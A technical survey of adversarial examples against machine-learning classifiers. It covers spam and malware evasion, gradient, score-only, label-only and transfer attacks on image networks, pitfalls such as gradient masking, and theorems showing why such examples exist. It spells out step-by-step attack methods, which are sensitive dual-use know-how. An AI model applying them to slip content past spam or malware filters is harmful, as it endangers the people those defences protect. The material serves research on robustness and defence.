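# Adversarial examples: why some risk cannot be removed, and how likely attackers are to exploit it

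## Adversarial examples and what is meant by unavoidable risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning system misjudge it. The alteration doesn't change what the input really is. The photograph still shows a dog, the email still advertises pills, and the file still installs a virus. Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes (spam or legitimate, harmful or harmless, one of a thousand kinds of object). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on these and related attacks between 2021 and July 2024.

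People often treat two questions in this literature as one. The first is whether anyone can build a classifier that has no adversarial examples, and the second is whether real attackers use such examples often enough to matter. Even a firm "no" to the first would tell us little about the second.

### Crossing the boundary

A two-class classifier typically computes a score from the input and compares that score with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) uses g(x) for this score, which is negative for legitimate inputs and positive for malicious ones. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which g(x) is zero. Training positions the boundary to separate the training examples, but does little to determine where it runs in regions without any. An attacker starts with an input on the malicious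 side and looks for a change that moves it to the other side.

Spam filters are a simple example of this. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on about half a million emails labelled by Hotmail users. Each filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word indicates spam and negative if it indicates legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total no longer exceeds the threshold.

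Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be blocked, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Adding words that are common in news reports or online discussion but rare in spam helped it get through. Without any access to the filter, a spammer needed about 112 of these words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 for a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which got through needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but this took more than 60,000 test messages. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade in this way even though it was better on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% less spam.

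With images, the change can be invisible. Higham (*Can We Rely on AI?*, 2023) took a photograph of a golden retriever that a small image-recognition network labels correctly and altered it using an attack program with access to the network's inner workings. The altered photograph looks the same to the eye, but the network labels it a cabbage butterfly. Higham chose the butterfly as the target label; the demonstration code behind the experiment targets a great white shark.

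### The definition

Let f be a classifier and x an input of true class y that f classifies correctly. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget ε if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad \text{and the true class of } x' \text{ is still } y.$$

Here d measures the size of the change. For images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255 of the brightness range. For the PDF files that Biggio and colleagues attacked, d is the number of added keywords, the tags that mark embedded objects in the file. Removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add them. Against a linear classifier, which sums weighted counts much as the spam filters do, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough.

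The third condition is the difficult one because no program can check it; a program that could would be a perfect classifier. Researchers therefore use a small ε as a substitute, since a change too slight to notice can't have turned a dog into a butterfly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the clearest version of this argument. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. Yet changing each value by .007, the smallest step in such an image once it is converted to the input scale of Google's GoogLeNet network, was enough to change the network's label.

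For spam and malware, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the input still serves the attacker's purpose. Adding a hundred words to a spam email is a large change, but the email still advertises the same product. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) write that the main misconception about evasion attacks (their term for attacks that use adversarial examples) is that the changes should be as small as possible. If an input only just crosses the decision boundary, the defender can stop it by slightly adjusting the threshold. The attacker does better to make whatever changes her purpose permits, so that the input is misclassified with high confidence.

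Small changes are usually harmless, which is part of why the flaw went unnoticed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared deliberate changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. For one small network, deliberate changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none.

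Accuracy therefore needs two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within a stated budget. The two can differ greatly. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy was 1% with a budget of .25, at which people still read the digits easily.

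Anyone can calculate the most damaging change exactly for a linear model like that one, but nobody can try every change on a deep network. A deep network's published robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs it still classified correctly under the strongest attack that someone ran, and a stronger attack can only lower that figure.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Attackers' knowledge varies more than their goals, and most of the field's vocabulary describes that knowledge.

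In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters. Few criminals have this access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows what the classifier is for and needs to know roughly which features it uses. For example, inserting code that never runs won't fool a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run.

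In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the target's parameters builds adversarial examples on a substitute model of her own and then uses them on the target. This works because examples crafted for one model can mislead others with different architectures and training data, a property that *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) calls transferability. The substitute can need much less training data than the target. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the target had seen, and succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target. But transfer is uneven. When Szegedy and colleagues tried examples made for one digit classifier on another, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

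A threat model also specifies how the attacker can reach the classifier. Early work assumed she could give it a file directly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) instead passed the altered images through a phone camera first, and a large fraction still produced errors. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that in a commercial product the classifier is only one component. Some network intrusion detectors, for instance, divert traffic that matches a known attack before any model sees it. Because a threat model can easily fail to match any real attacker, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) proposes that anyone who studies one in the name of security should supply at least one realistic case that fits it.

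All these attacks target a finished classifier without changing it. Two related attacks, poisoning and model extraction, do not count as adversarial examples. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the training process, sometimes to plant a hidden trigger. Model extraction, or model theft, uses queries to work out a model's parameters or design. It matters here only because a stolen copy works very well as the substitute model in a transfer attack.

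### From spam to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but it became a practical problem with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed how to defeat linear spam filters, assuming that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, then added noise to the images after filters learned to read them. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDFs past one, and they credited the nonlinearity. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers defeats them too. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar weakness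 in image networks while studying what the networks had learned, rather than their security. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected to see objects visibly change shape, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. They coined the name "adversarial examples". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks' largely linear behaviour was enough to explain the effect, and gave a fast way to produce it.

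### Two meanings of "unavoidable"

Someone who calls adversarial examples unavoidable may mean that no classifier could be free of them, which is a mathematical claim that requires a theorem. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives theorems that cover any classifier, but only on data that a specified kind of random process generates. One result is that two accurate classifiers of such data will probably share small perturbations that change both their answers. This theorem also requires that neither classifier put more than about half of all inputs in one class. Some such condition is necessary because a filter that calls every email legitimate has no adversarial examples in the theorem's sense, since no change to an email will alter its answer.

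Higham points out that escaping such a theorem requires making one of its assumptions fail. For example, several theorems assume data with very many dimensions, but natural images may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues give another reason for caution about the strong claim. A large enough neural network can represent practically any function, including one whose answer stays constant near each training example, though training may never find that function.

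The other meaning is that nobody currently knows how to remove the flaw. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and list many that stronger attacks later broke. Some methods prove that no change below a given size will alter a model's answer on a particular input, but the proofs cover only a share of inputs, and the methods tend to lower the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

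A decade of broken defences does not prove that a robust defence is impossible. A theorem that some adversarial example always exists also does not rule out a useful defence, which could leave so few examples, or such conspicuous ones, that attackers give up. People often conclude that a defence cannot be built because nobody has managed it, and this error mostly goes unremarked. Vassilev and colleagues avoid it by writing that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions".

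### Risk is a product

Neither meaning of "unavoidable" amounts to a statement about risk. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome. For a classifier it helps to split that into three factors:

$$\text{expected loss per input} = p \times s \times c,$$

where p is the attack rate (the share of inputs that come from attackers), s is the share of those attacks that succeed, and c is the cost of each success. A permanent flaw means that s never reaches zero, and the product can still be tiny. The figures below are invented, purely to show how the factors trade off.

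| System | Attack rate | Success rate | Cost per success | Loss per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App that sorts holiday photos | 1 in 10 million | 100% | $1 | $0.10 |
| Spam filter | 1 in 2 | 2% | $0.01 | $100 |
| Malware scanner at a bank | 1 in 10 million | 10% | $10 million | $100,000 |

Every attack on the photo app succeeds, but this is not worth worrying about. The bank's scanner is attacked just as rarely and stops nine attacks in ten, yet its expected loss is a million times greater because each successful attack does far more damage.

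In practice the factors are linked, because attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its gains. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million emails through, but think even 10,000 may be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A defence that only makes attacks harder can therefore lower p without removing the vulnerability.

An attack's success rate can also fall while the flaw remains. Under Lowd and Meek's strongest attack, which added up to 100 words per message, the maximum entropy filter let through 99.94% of the spam it had previously blocked. After they retrained it on a sample of the attacked messages, it blocked almost exactly as much of the attacked spam as it had of the original spam. But that test reused the old word lists, and a spammer can look for new words. Lowd and Meek conclude that no filter is safe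 and that the only remedy they know is to retrain often.

### Which evidence bears on which factor

A laboratory attack measures s for an attacker whose knowledge and powers the experimenter has chosen. It can prove that a flaw exists, but it doesn't measure p. A theorem can show that s stays above zero for a certain kind of data, without showing that real photographs or emails are data of that kind. Experiments on causes help to separate flaws that come from the data from flaws that come from the way people train models, which affects how much we can reasonably hope for a cure. Measurements of defences report s after the best attack so far, so they go out of date quickly. Tests on commercial products include all the components around the model, but researchers run them and don't need the attack to make money. Surveys of practitioners record what defenders have noticed and what worries them,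 which may differ from what is happening to them. A cost calculation can show how large p must be before a sturdier but less accurate model is worth using, but it can't estimate p itself.

Only records of real attackers give direct evidence of the attack rate, but these records miss some successful attacks. An adversarial example that gets past the classifier appears in the log as an ordinary input unless a person or another system catches it later.

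## How attacks on accurate classifiers work

An attack on an image classifier is a search for an image x′, within the budget ε of the original x, that the classifier labels wrongly. The attacker can't try every possible image, even when the images are small. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If the attacker only raised or lowered each value by the full budget, there would still be 2^3072 possible images. She needs to know which way to change each value, and how she finds out depends on her access to the classifier.

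### Small changes that add up

Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. If she raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all her changes push the score in the same direction, and it moves by

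$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If she flips a coin for each value instead, the changes are just as large, but about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so most of the effect cancels. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score typically moves by

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The deliberate change therefore moves the score √3072, or about 55, times as far as the random one typically does. If the score has to move by 0.5 to cross the threshold, the deliberate change crosses it easily, but the random change would need an effect almost 29 standard deviations from its average.

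This is Goodfellow and colleagues' argument with numbers filled in. In their notation, a score with n inputs and weights of average size m can shift by εmn. The budget, ε, limits each value separately, so a larger image gives the attacker more values to change without making any one change more visible. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, a deliberate change shifts the score about 388 times as much as a random change of the same size. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise had no effect even when it was larger than the deliberate changes.

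### One step along the gradient

A network's loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class y of an image x. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. The closest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can also compute the gradient for pixels, so anyone with the parameters can get the whole gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

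The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

This is the worst change within the budget for a linear classifier, and often a good approximation of it for a deep network. With a budget of .25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network that normally makes very few errors misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are on a different scale from the raw images, a budget of .1 gave an error rate of about 87%.

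The approximation assumes that the gradient at x still describes the network at a distance ε from x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and are linear within each one. An image and its gradient-sign counterpart lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The finding undermines the assumption that a single linear function describes the network all the way to the altered image, but the attack can still work because the attacker only needs most of the gradient's signs to be right.

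The one-step method is weak when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested it on a network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. It succeeded on every image when any wrong label would do, but on only 2% when they picked the wrong label at random in advance, however large a step they allowed. A version that takes many small steps succeeded on 99% with labels picked the same way.

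### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* had already done this. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. People call it projected gradient descent, although the attacker is climbing the loss. Its update rule is

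$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The projection takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit. It also keeps every value within the valid brightness range. The search starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker with time to spare can run it again from other starting points. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

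In their experiments, extra steps made the attack more effective. They attacked a network that had gone through adversarial training, which means they trained it on images that they attacked anew as training went on. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps, and 45.8% after 20 steps.

A search that only moves toward higher loss can get stuck on a low peak. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of images and ran the attack on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at points far apart from one another but with almost the same loss, and there were no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that their runs could have missed an isolated higher peak. The conjecture also does not cover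 networks whose gradients are useless, which they did not test here.

### The smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Szegedy and colleagues had asked the same question in 2013, but Carlini and Wagner found a much better way to pose it to an optimiser. Let Z(x′) be the scores that the network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. The attack minimises

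$$\lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

When κ is zero, f is positive while another class scores higher than class t, and falls to zero once class t's score matches the highest of the others. From then on, the optimiser can lower its objective only by making x′ more like the original. An attacker who wants a more confident error can set κ higher, which forces class t to lead by a margin.

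The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the optimiser stays near the original image. If it is too large, the optimiser reaches class t but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. They also replace each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number w, so the optimiser can change w freely without producing an invalid image.

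Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used. Its gradient is tiny near the original image, where the network's confidence is high, and grows steeply further away, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

On ImageNet, a version of the attack that minimises the largest change to any pixel value made the classifier output a randomly chosen class every time, with an average largest change of 0.006, or about 1.5/255. A version that minimises the number of altered pixels changed an average of 410 out of 89,401. These attacks take a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 optimiser steps for each, or 200,000 gradients per image. Even so, they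 report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image on 2016 hardware.

### Attacks that use only scores

An attacker who can't get a classifier's parameters may still be able to submit images and read the scores it returns. She could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and seeing how the scores change, but a single gradient for a 224-by-224 colour image would take about 150,000 queries. Earlier score-based attacks were mostly ways to estimate the gradient with fewer queries, but *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't estimate it at all.

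The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour within it up or down from its original value by the full budget, and submits the result. It keeps the square only if the true class's lead over its closest rival has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops at the first wrong label.

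The attack is little more than guessing, but its square patches suit convolutional image networks. These networks pass small square filters over the picture, and a square patch of one colour completely fills a filter at more positions than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and chose the sign of each change independently, the attack needed 401 queries on average, up from 73.

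They tested it on three ordinary ImageNet networks with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the opening stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the images. These figures are for a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and attacks that accept any wrong label. Attacks with a smaller budget or a particular target class would take more queries.

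### Attacks that use only the final label

Some systems return a decision and nothing else. While the label stays the same, the attacker learns nothing about whether she is getting closer, so nudging the original image is no help. At the decision boundary, however, a tiny change can flip the label, and each answer tells her something. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built an attack on this. The comparison of black-box attacks in *Back in Black* (2021) sets out the procedure in roughly this order:

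1. Add random noise to the original image until the label changes. The result usually looks terrible, but it is on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Test the image halfway between the noisy one and the original, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. From the boundary, submit a batch of copies with small random changes. The copies that get the wrong label show which way the boundary faces, and averaging them gives an estimate of the gradient.
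4. Take a step in that direction, then search back towards the original as in step 2. Repeat until the image is close enough to the original to pass for it.

Chen and colleagues report that this attack takes significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. It still needs many, because each query reveals only which side of the boundary an image is on. Lowd and Meek's spammer likewise learned only whether each message got through, and needed tens of thousands of test messages.

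### Transfer attacks and why they carry over

A transfer attacker runs one of the gradient methods on her substitute model and submits only the finished image to the target. If adversarial examples were rare flukes at exact points in image space, an image that fooled the substitute would fool the target only by chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point in input space. Any change that points even partly along the target's gradient will raise its loss, and a large enough one will cause an error. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights, an attacker's substitute might match the sign of only 60% of the weights, when guessing would match about half. Her change would then push the score the right way at 60% of the values and the wrong way at 40%. The score would move by a fifth of the maximum, or about 0.19,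 which is still eleven times the typical effect of random changes.

Models tend to agree because they learn the same task from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The averaged predictions were wrong 91.1% of the time under an attack designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9% of the time under an attack designed against just one. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the linear classifier was replaced by a very different kind of model, whose units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that shared linear behaviour explains only part of this.

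The largest recent measurement comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. With ordinary substitutes, the attacks raised the average error rate of 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers from 6% to 77%. For 68 ready-trained ImageNet models from PyTorch, a widely used software library, the error rate rose from 24% to 57%. The ImageNet error rate ranged from 26% with the weakest attack, barely above the 24% without an attack, to 71% with the best one.

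Attacks also work less well when only the substitute or only the target was designed to resist them. When Fenaux and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers using substitutes designed to resist attack, the average error rate fell from 77% to between 21% and 28%, depending on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues tested attacks on their adversarially trained network. A 7-step attack computed on the network itself left 50.0% accuracy. The same attack left 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack, when computed on a copy trained only on clean images.

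Fenaux and colleagues' figures probably overstate somewhat how well an outside attacker would do. Transfer attackers in such studies typically use substitute models trained on the same dataset as the target, which is easy when that dataset is public and harder when it is a company's private data.

### What each attack requires

| Attack | Access to the target | Queries to the target | Computation per image |
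|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | Parameters | None | One gradient |
| Projected gradient descent | Parameters | None | One gradient per step, often 7 to 100 steps for each start |
| Carlini and Wagner | Parameters | None | Up to 200,000 gradients |
| Square Attack | Scores | Averages of 31 to 197 on ordinary ImageNet networks | No gradients |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Final labels | More than with scores | No gradients |
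| Transfer | None before the attack | One submission | Gradients on a substitute, plus training it if no ready-made one will do |

Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic of the three kinds because these attacks avoid two obstacles. Companies usually keep their parameters secret, which rules out gradient methods, and they can limit how many queries a user sends, which hampers query attacks.

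That seems right for a private system with a strict query limit, but it is less convincing in general. Many capable models have public parameters, and anyone who builds a product on one gives attackers white-box access, or something close to it. When a system returns scores, a query limit also has to be very low to help much. Against ResNet-50, half of the successful Square Attacks needed 11 queries or fewer, and no service could block a customer for sending 11 photographs. Hiding the scores would probably help more, since the attacker would then have only labels to use.

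Transfer attacks also have a drawback, because the attacker doesn't find out whether an image works until she uses it for real. In a query attack, she can see from the classifier's responses when she has succeeded.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example within the budget, because anyone can check the result. When an attack fails, there may be no such example, or the attack may have missed it.

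An attack can fail on a classifier that still has adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, a training method, cut the success rate of published attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and Carlini and Wagner worked out why. During training, the method divides the network's class scores by a constant, such as 100, before turning them into probabilities, and the network compensates by producing scores roughly 100 times as large. The finished classifier skips the division, which puts its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of the loss to exactly zero. Attacks that follow this gradient then have no direction to follow, so they stop. Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image.

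Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can let an attacker with less access do better. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with a limit on the overall size of the change to each image. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the parameters and 100 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the Square Attack, which used only the network's output scores, reduced it to 2.4%.

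Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers can't weaken a test by tuning it badly:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if, for example, fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, and then carries on from the best image so far.
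- Auto-PGD with a ratio of scores aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the gap between two classes by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by 100 makes no difference to the search.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, again for nine wrong classes.
- The Square Attack gets up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

With 100 steps per run, the three gradient attacks can take 1,900 steps in all for each image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, which gives the chain

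$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after all four attacks} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after any one of them}.$$

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate 49 models from published papers on defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, only four points below its clean accuracy, and 35.82% under the Square Attack, but 0% under both FAB and the other version of Auto-PGD. A researcher who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have reported that a model with no robustness was almost perfectly defended.

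When the upper bound on robust accuracy is zero, it is exact, because accuracy can't go any lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports this result for a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 0%. Every image it classifies correctly therefore has an adversarial example within that budget. Networks trained to resist attack do much better, so their true robust accuracy could be lower than the upper bound.

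Nobody knows how wide that gap is, but later work has found some of it. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Guo's attack targets networks in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search. Because of this gap, *RobustBench* (2021), a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that a test needing less computation, 40 steps of projected gradient descent, tends to give a figure only about one point higher than AutoAttack's.

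Searches still miss adversarial examples on newer kinds of network. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. When they limited only the total change to the image, a version of Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of images. When they also prevented any single value from changing by more than 4/255, success rose to 67.25%. Every change allowed under both limits was also allowed under the first alone, so the first search had missed adversarial examples that its limit allowed. The extra limit probably led the optimiser to better regions of the search space.

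Strictly, the upper bound also assumes that every successful attack leaves the image's true class unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their most robust CIFAR-10 model, and estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly one in ten of them. Those images count against the model on the leaderboard, but they aren't adversarial examples.

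## Proofs that some adversarial examples must exist

Any proof that every possible classifier has adversarial examples must assume something about the data. The best-known proofs date from 2018, and nearly all of them use a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If inputs are spread out in certain ways, any set that contains a reasonable share of them lies close to almost all the others. So if a classifier gets a reasonable share of these inputs wrong, most inputs are close to an error.

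### The argument for normally distributed data

The easiest case to calculate is an input made of independent values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. With 3,072 values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical input has length √3072, or about 55. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of these inputs, and its designer can choose which 1%. The designer wants the errors to be as far as possible from the correctly classified inputs.

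Gathering the errors behind a flat boundary is better than scattering them, because a scattered error puts the inputs on every side of it at risk. For example, the errors could be exactly the inputs whose first value is above 2.33. This region has the right size, since a standard normal value exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time. But at least half of all inputs still lie within 2.33 of an error, because half have a positive first value, and an attacker can push any of those into the region by raising that value by at most 2.33. By comparison, two random inputs are typically 78 apart.

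The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, proves that no other arrangement of the errors does better. For any error region E and any distance r,

$$P(x \text{ lies within } r \text{ of } E) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E)) + r\big),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, a distance of 2.33 gives Φ(0), which is one half. Doubling the distance to 4.65 gives 99%.

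Making the classifier more accurate helps little. If its error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error. That is roughly twice the distance at 1%, but less than a tenth of the length of an input.

The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality, so the distance to the nearest error stays the same as dimensions are added, while inputs get longer. In three dimensions, a typical input has length 1.7, so a change of 2.33 would be longer than the input itself. In 3,072 dimensions, the same change is 4% of the input's length.

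### Theorems that cover every classifier

Real data are not normally distributed, so the theorems differ mainly in what they assume instead.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies points on two concentric spheres, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. It proves that if a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least half, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.1. The average distance is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole, but in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

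They also trained a network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent, confined to the surface of the sphere, still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Across three network designs and several sizes of training set, the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows for each network's error rate.

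Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the sphere with any concentrated space. They define α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. In a concentrated space, α(b) shrinks quickly as b grows. The theorem has two parts:

1. If the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
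2. If α(b₂) is at most γ, then all but a share γ of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

Suppose part 1 is false, so at least half of all inputs are safe, meaning further than b₁ from every error. The definition of α then implies that at most a share α(b₁) of all inputs lie further than b₁ from the safe inputs. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error lies within b₁ of a safe input, which contradicts the definition of safe. Part 2 follows from applying the definition of α again, this time to the inputs within b₁ of an error, which part 1 shows make up at least half of the space.

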